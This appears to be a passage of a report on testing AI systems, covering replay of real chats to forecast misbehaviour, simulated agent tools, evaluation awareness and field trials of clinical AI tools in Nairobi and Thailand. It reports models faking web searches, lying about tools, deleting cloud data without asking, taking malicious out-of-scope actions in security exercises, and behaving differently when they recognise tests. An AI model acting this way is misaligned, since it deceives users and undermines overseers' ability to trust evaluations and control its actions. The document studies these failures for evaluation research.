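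The team had predicted that the simulation would beat last release's rates overall, but the results did not support this. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The scoring rule penalises forecasts that make the actual counts improbable, so common categories dominate the score. The simulation did much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts, and these differences almost cancelled out. It came closer than last release's rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less.

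Williams and colleagues also report two mistakes they found after seeing the outcomes. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the last release's rates look like a worse forecast than they were. Another error had made the estimates from challenging prompts look less accurate too. After the corrections, the simulation still estimated rates better than the challenging prompts did (p = 0.047, compared with 0.006 before), but the researchers no longer treat this comparison as confirmatory.

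There is less evidence for the audit step. The researchers know of only one significant new misbehaviour in these releases, **calculator hacking**, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Their automated audit would have found it before release, but they established this afterwards and only for this one, fairly common behaviour.

The audit of real conversations found no new behaviours in GPT-5.4. The team calculated that it could rule out new behaviours occurring in more than about 0.003% of conversations. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 examples on average and almost certainly at least 10. The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour with 10 or more examples, which nobody has shown.

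### Why some forecasts failed

The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. It predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast. It also predicted that the rate would fall, but it tripled.

An error like this can come from outdated openings or from an unrealistic replay. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. The forecast's error is then the product of two ratios:

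forecast / actual = (replay on old openings / replay on own openings) × (replay on own openings / actual)

The first ratio measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations in place of GPT-5.4's. The second measures the effect of differences between the replay environment and the real product, because the model and the source of the openings are the same in both rates. The two errors can also cancel. If old openings doubled a rate and the environment halved it, the forecast would be right by luck.

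The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed.

It may still be worth reducing outdated openings by sampling from the latest weeks. Within a single release, the typical category's rate varied more from week to week than it changed between releases. Shifts in use may explain only part of that variation, because OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during those weeks.

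OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger. A developer who sees an alarming forecast therefore has to check whether the replay itself caused it. OpenAI has since used the method before a release, replaying GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.5 to estimate rates of disallowed content.

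### Replaying tasks that use tools

Replay is hardest for agents, which may search the web, edit files and send messages hundreds of times in one task. The developer can't restore every website and file to its earlier state, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. The imitator could see the original task record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of online services. A judge was shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator lacked these resources and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.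 GPT-5.4 served as both imitator and judge, so a stronger judge might still find differences.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a later use, in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Astra's rate was 53% lower, but with so few flags, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Both models started from the same openings, so the comparison is not affected by users choosing different models for different tasks.

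### A public version with WildChat

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who accepted free access to a chatbot. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, they replayed the openings of about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with rates from ChatGPT.

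Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of about 3 on average. For misaligned behaviour, such as concealing uncertainty, the average factor was 3.6 when the grader could read the model's reasoning and 4.0 when it saw only the reply and tool use, as an outsider would. About 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to check a limit such as the telephone company's 1%.

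Williams and colleagues compared WildChat with recent ChatGPT openings for three of the models. Predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the ChatGPT openings. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing.

Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, as for the other categories. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a greeting. The 37-fold difference is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour, since six of those eight categories are the agentic ones. A few very large errors may dominate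 one kind of average but not the other.

Outsiders can compare different companies' models by replaying the openings of public conversations. The same researchers replayed 10,000 WildChat openings with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial safety tests, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Petri is meant to provoke rare and serious misbehaviour, which WildChat openings seldom do, so the rankings may agree because both mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts.

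### When inputs look like tests

A test set can have the right mix of topics and still be unrepresentative if its inputs look like tests. A model with **evaluation awareness**, the ability to tell that it is being tested, may behave differently in use. Inputs that look like tests are common in the test set and rare in use, and reweighting can't correct for this difference if almost every test input looks like a test.

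Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also searched for "metagaming", any reasoning about how others will grade or monitor the model.

| Source of inputs | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
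|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| AIME (mathematics questions) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 27% | 62% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or doing homework.

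These results come from the most favourable case for replay, because GPT-5.2 had written both the original conversations and the new replies. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation that another model began, and the earlier model's writing can affect how test-like the conversation seems. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), conversations written by Anthropic's Claude looked more like real use than others did, whichever model judged them. Which model had written a conversation explained 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and regenerating up to the last nine messages barely reduced that share.

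Another reason for caution is that models may recognize replayed coding tasks as tests. OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on 9.6% of replayed tasks and in GPT-5.6 Sol's on 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced that traffic, so differences between models may explain some of the gap. OpenAI puts more weight on its realism test, in which the judge mistook Astra's replayed run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra also had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, so awareness expressed in their reasoning does not explain the improvement.

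Other measurements suggest that newer models recognise tests more easily. Li and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The models' AUROC for telling them apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Because the models were asked directly, these figures don't show how often a model considers the question on its own, and a model could also answer dishonestly.

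Searching a model's reasoning has the opposite weakness, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate WildChat inputs from test inputs using six models' internal activations, while at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. The classifiers may have partly picked up differences in writing style, so this doesn't prove that the models recognised the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, compares stated awareness in safety tests and in deployment traffic, and warns that a model may be aware of a test without saying so.

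Models can behave worse when they recognise a test. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) rewrote 371 role-playing scenarios to look more like real requests and gave both versions to six models. Deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average with the rewritten versions, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13.

But the rewriting seems to have changed more than the scenarios' realism. One original scenario casts the model as an employee spreading rumours about a colleague. In the rewritten version, a user asks for advice on undermining that colleague. A model might play a liar in a story but refuse to help a real user undermine someone, whether or not it identifies the scenario as a test.

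A model's awareness of being tested can make a safety result almost impossible to interpret. The research group Apollo Research tested Astra before release, and OpenAI reports that the model stated such awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

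The UK AI Security Institute had a similar difficulty interpreting bad behaviour. In simulated security exercises whose rules did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs, and it often reasoned that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. But the institute notes that other developers' models have wrongly called real systems simulated and then acted outside their limits.

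### What replay leaves out

The ChatGPT forecasts cover only some of OpenAI's users. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through Codex or other companies' software. A firm that builds a product on the model can't assume the forecasts apply to its own customers.

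Replay also covers only the kinds of requests that current users already make. If a new model can control a phone for the first time, old conversations will contain few requests to do so. The GPT-5 releases were similar enough for the openings of old conversations to work fairly well, but the researchers warn against assuming this will hold after a large change in what a model can do.

Stopping after one reply misses problems that build up over a conversation, such as a user's growing emotional dependence. In early experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Their comparison of openings also captures part of this buildup, because GPT-5.4's own openings include its earlier replies. Using GPT-5.2's openings instead changed each rate by a factor of at most about 2.5.

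The final check can't detect errors that the grader makes both before and after release. Suppose a type of failure occurs in 2 of 100,000 replies, and the grader catches both but also wrongly flags 10 harmless replies. It will report 12 failures in both the simulation and real use, so the forecast will look perfect although the true rate is a sixth of the reported rate. For rare failures, people need to read the flagged replies, and a sample of unflagged ones to estimate how many failures the grader misses. Detecting some categories of failure also depends on the model's written reasoning revealing what it intended, which future models' reasoning may not do.

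### Rare and severe failures

A sample of 100,000 replies can't measure a rate below 1 in 100,000, because a single flagged reply already gives that rate. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no failures. The telephone company needed about 300 calls to support a limit of 1%. By the same calculation, a developer who finds no failures in 100,000 independent replies can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at 1 in 200,000 messages.

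Some failures are serious enough to matter at much lower rates. A failure that occurs in 1 of every 10 million replies has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million replies. A developer would need to simulate about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A service that sends 100 million replies a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

Targeted tests can find these failures with far fewer inputs. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 contains a certain kind of dangerous request, and the model gives harmful help with 1% of them. The failure then occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations, but testing the model on 500 such requests, written or collected on purpose, would have a 99% chance of exposing it. The developer can estimate how common these requests are by counting them in old conversations, whether or not the model failed on them. A million conversations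 should contain about ten.

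## Testing the whole system with its users

Replaying old conversations shows how a model replies to what people have typed, but not what they do with the reply. Suppose people describe their symptoms to a chatbot. It names the right condition 95% of the time when it has all the relevant facts and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If 70% of people mention all the facts, the chatbot names the right condition for

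0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5%

of them. If 60% of those people recognise the right suggestion and act on it, the system works for 49% of its users.

A test on complete case descriptions would give a score of 95%, and a test on a perfect random sample of real messages would give about 82%, both well above 49%. Improving the model from 95% to 99% would help fewer than 2 more people in 100. If 80% of people acted on a correct suggestion, the system would help 16 more in 100.

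An evaluator also needs to know how many people would succeed without the system. A 49% success rate with the system is an improvement if 30% would have succeeded alone, but a decline if 60% would have.

### From scripted users to randomised trials

This table lists methods for testing a system together with its users, roughly in order of increasing realism and cost. It shows how each method would apply to the telephone company's plan to cancel orders automatically.

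| Method | What the company does | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted users | Plays prepared calls, with fixed answers to any questions | The system works when callers follow the script |
| Recruited people | Pays people to phone about imaginary orders | People like these can complete these tasks |
| Silent running | Lets the software decide on real calls, while agents act without seeing its decisions | How often the software would have acted differently from agents |
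| Pilot | Switches the software on in one region, under close watch | The system is feasible, and certain problems need fixing |
| Randomised trial | Assigns calls or agents at random to the software or the usual process | The software changes the rate of wrong cancellations by a measured amount |

Unlike silent running, which hospitals also use to test models locally, a pilot can show how people respond to the system. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, advise researchers to limit their claims from a pilot to feasibility and lessons for the next version, because a small test that changes while it runs is a poor measure of effectiveness.

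Organisations that can't randomise often compare results before and after launch. Suppose agents wrongly cancelled 2.6%, 2.4%, 2.2% and 2.0% of orders in the four months before a company launched its software, and the rate averaged 1.7% over the next three. The average fell by 0.6 percentage points, but it would have fallen to 1.6% if the earlier trend had continued, so the software may have made things slightly worse. Wilder and Zhou recommend at least reporting the trend before launch and any change in the mix of people served.

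For randomised trials, they recommend publishing the analysis plan in advance and calculating how large an effect the trial could detect. The researchers also have to choose whether to randomise calls or agents. The company can switch its software on for single calls, but if agents learn from an on-screen aid, they will use what they learned in calls without it. In that case, the company should randomise agents.

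### Members of the public with medical questions

In a 2026 study, Bean and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public, some of whom used one of three language models. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* summarises the results. The models did well when the researchers tested them alone, but people who used them were no better than a control group at choosing an appropriate kind of care and were worse at identifying relevant conditions.

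Bean and colleagues traced the gap to the incomplete information that people and models gave each other, and to people's difficulty using the models' suggestions. Testing the models on more medical questions with complete case descriptions would not have revealed either problem.

The participants made decisions about imaginary illnesses. Someone with a real pain can answer questions about it that a written scenario doesn't cover, and has more reason to keep asking. The study is still strong evidence that a model's score alone can't support a claim about its users, but it is weaker evidence of how often real patients would make the wrong decision.

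Medical training doesn't guarantee that users will benefit from a model that performs well alone. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians were given either a language model or conventional resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed strongly alone. The trial was small and could have missed a modest benefit.

### ARIA

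NIST has tried to combine several of these methods in one programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). In the pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, five organisations submitted seven applications built on language models. Each application performed one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel.

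Testing took place at three levels. Model testing used a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. Field testing is meant to show an application's effects "under regular use by people" (NIST, 2024), so testers pursued their own goals within the task and then filled in a questionnaire. The tasks stand in for more serious ones. For example, a spoiler represents private or dangerous information that an application should withhold.

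The full report from NIST (2025) gives example risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The first three columns of scores come from trained annotators who read the conversations, and the last comes from the field testers.

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Field testers' own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
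| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. Application A looked much safer on fixed prompts than in conversations with people, while C looked much riskier on fixed prompts. This could be partly because the fixed lists were short, with five prompts for travel, three for television and eight for meals. Users of B rated it worse than annotators did, while users of A and C rated those applications better than annotators did.

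These scores have no margins of error, so they are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of a pattern. NIST plans to add measures of uncertainty. The questionnaire in the pilot's field testing asked people how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but nobody checked whether they cooked it or whether it suited their diet.

ARIA is meant to help organisations understand how their systems behave and to inform future standards, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. It doesn't certify products. The latest publication NIST lists, an Evaluation Planning Manual dated 18 September 2026, sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

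### Eye screening in Thai clinics

An early study of a medical AI system in daily use concerned diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) had compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them gradable, meaning clear enough to assess.

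For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then studied such a system by observing and interviewing nurses in eleven Thai clinics. The fieldwork took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Under the existing process, a nurse assessed each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Nurses varied in how well they could read the photographs, so faster and more consistent results would have been useful.

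Beede and colleagues found that nurses at the clinics, who had limited resources, could not always take photographs that met the system's threshold for image quality. Poor lighting made clear photographs harder to take, and slow internet connections delayed the work. These conditions affected the nurses' workflow and the patients' experience as well as the model's performance.

The laboratory score left this problem out because it covered only gradable images. If a model is 95% accurate on gradable photographs but rejects the photographs of 20% of patients, it gives a correct result to only 76% of patients. Patients whose photographs are rejected need a new photograph or a referral, which may mean a hospital trip for someone with healthy eyes.

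Accuracy seems to have held up in Thai clinics. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a prospective study that screened 7,940 patients for inclusion between December 2018 and March 2020 and analysed 7,651. The system was 94.7% accurate in detecting vision-threatening disease, with a specialist checking every image. Clinics referred 31.5% of patients for reasons that included eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable photographs. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of them travelled because of an ungradable photograph.

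Observation and interviews are good ways to uncover such problems, but they don't measure how common the problems are or whether screening saves anyone's sight. Beede and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of research alongside accuracy studies, before a system is widely used.

### An AI aid in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during a visit. A green response means no concern, a yellow one is optional reading, and a red one opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's development and effects. Most of the researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, and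 OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Much of the development went into fitting the tool into a visit. In the first version, officers had to request advice, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back, so Penda moved the check to when the officer finished a section of the notes. After launch, staff watching officers at work found that responses had slowed because so many clinics were using the tool at once. Engineers reduced the average wait to under three seconds.

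From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics. The analysis covered 20,589 visits to 57 officers with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 officers without it. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had used AI. The table covers the main period, from 1 March. Its error rates are calculated from the published reductions.

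| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

This is a favourable result in ordinary care, but the physicians judged the officers' notes rather than the visits themselves. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long for officers with the tool and 490 for those without it. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect fuller records of similar care. The physicians also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

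The benefit depended on more than the model. Penda ran the tool silently for officers in the comparison group to count the warnings they would have seen. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning, so officers with the tool were often not acting on its advice. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches and showed each officer how they ranked against others. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. Treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool in the first month, a difference that chance could explain. The later 13% reduction is an estimate of the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

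Running the tool silently also raised an ethical problem. In one comparison-group visit, it produced several red warnings about a young adult with chest pain, who died. Korom and colleagues judge that the warnings might have prevented the lapse in care if the officer had seen and followed them. An organisation that runs a system silently should decide beforehand whether anyone will watch for the most serious warnings, even though stepping in would slightly weaken the comparison.

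Patients' own reports showed no clear difference. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those treated with AI assistance and 4.3% of those treated without it said they were not feeling better (p = 0.23), but only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a poor measure of quality. Those who received inappropriate medicine did so less often than those who received only appropriate medicine (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they received what they expected.

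### The 2026 trial

A randomised trial of an almost identical tool began at Penda four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts.

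Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment may have reversed the direction because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, and another supplied 401 control patients and 1,088 AI patients. If some clinics see sicker people, the raw percentages partly reflect which clinics the patients attended.

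The estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about

2 × 2.8² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² ≈ 21,600 patients.

Randomising officers increases this number, because one officer's patients tend to have similar results. With 91 patients per officer and a correlation of 0.01 between their results, the trial would need 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9 times as many patients, or about 41,000.

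The trial did support the earlier finding about records. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI. For treatment plans, the odds were 1.71 times as high. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the tool improves what officers document and plan, but they don't establish that patients recover more often.

Part of the explanation may be that officers did not always follow the tool's advice. The experts examined 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed 20% of the warnings, partly followed 57% and did not follow 23%. Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Some control officers may also have learned from the tool during the first study, which would have reduced the difference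 between the groups.

Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. An officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The case is evidence that the tool can help, but it may have little or no effect on the results of a trial that counts failures over two weeks.

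### CIRCLE and FRAME

Unlike the Nairobi researchers, many organisations that buy AI do not know what they want to measure, and CIRCLE is meant to help them. Holmes and colleagues developed their version of CIRCLE's first stage, which produces the context brief, within the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. Reva Schwartz, a co-author of both proposals, had earlier helped write NIST's plan for ARIA.

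A computer test can show whether small changes to an application alter how the rail operator's hiring tool ranks it. To measure over-reliance on the tool, someone has to observe the screeners at work, perhaps for months if they rely on it more as they get used to it.

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) suggest using red teaming to find possible failures and field testing to measure how much they occur in regular use. They call a system's immediate outputs first-order effects and the longer-term results of using it second-order effects. Benchmarks measure first-order effects, so they cannot show whether employees will lose skills, the second-order effect that worries the rail operator.

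ARIA has already produced pilot data. The case for CIRCLE would be more convincing if two similar organisations evaluated the same product, one with the full process and one with a short checklist, and later compared which problems each had missed.

### Whether such studies are worth the time and cost

Critics object, with good reason, that trial results can be out of date by the time they are published. The 2026 trial enrolled its patients in 12 weeks, but its results appeared almost a year after enrolment ended. They describe a tool built on GPT-4o, and newer models were already available. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a benchmark for one moment, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. They also decided against extending the trial because measuring a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths could have required more than 100,000 patients.

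However, many of the findings will still apply after the model is replaced, because the reasons behind the numbers go out of date more slowly than the numbers themselves. Faster, more accurate advice still arrives too late if the officer has already explained the treatment, and a better eye-screening model still needs a usable photograph.

Replacing the model can still change how people respond. If the new model issues twice as many red warnings, officers may start to ignore them. Penda could check for this easily, because its tool works with any general-purpose model. It could run stored visits through the new model and compare the warnings with the old model's, then run the new model on current visits without showing officers its warnings. A further trial would be worthwhile if the warnings differed substantially or if the new model seemed likely to bring a much larger benefit.

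Random assignment can also be inexpensive when an organisation is introducing a system in stages anyway. Penda had decided to start with half its officers, and chose them at random. It used records that officers were already keeping, although many clinics could not afford to pay physicians to review thousands of visits. Korom and colleagues found that language models' ratings agreed with the physicians' ratings at least as well as the physicians' ratings agreed with one another. But the models' ratings showed larger benefits for history-taking and treatment than the physicians' ratings did, possibly because AI Consult had already steered officers towards notes that a language model would rate highly. An organisation that uses automated raters should therefore have people check a random subset of the ratings.

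These studies are generally hard to compare because each has its own users, outcomes and usual practice. A 13% reduction in errors at Penda, for example, can't be ranked against a result from another country. A buyer choosing between ten models therefore still needs a common test. In July 2026, NIST (2026) opened a separate programme, AITE, that compares models on the same unseen data with the same metrics. The buyer could use results like these to choose one or two candidates, then test those with its own staff.

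How large and long a trial must be depends heavily on the outcome it measures. The telephone company can randomise individual calls, provided the agents who handle the other calls never see the software's decisions. If agents wrongly cancel 2% of orders and the software 1%, a trial of about 4,600 cancellation calls would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A busy line might receive that many in a few weeks, so the company could repeat the trial whenever it changed the model.
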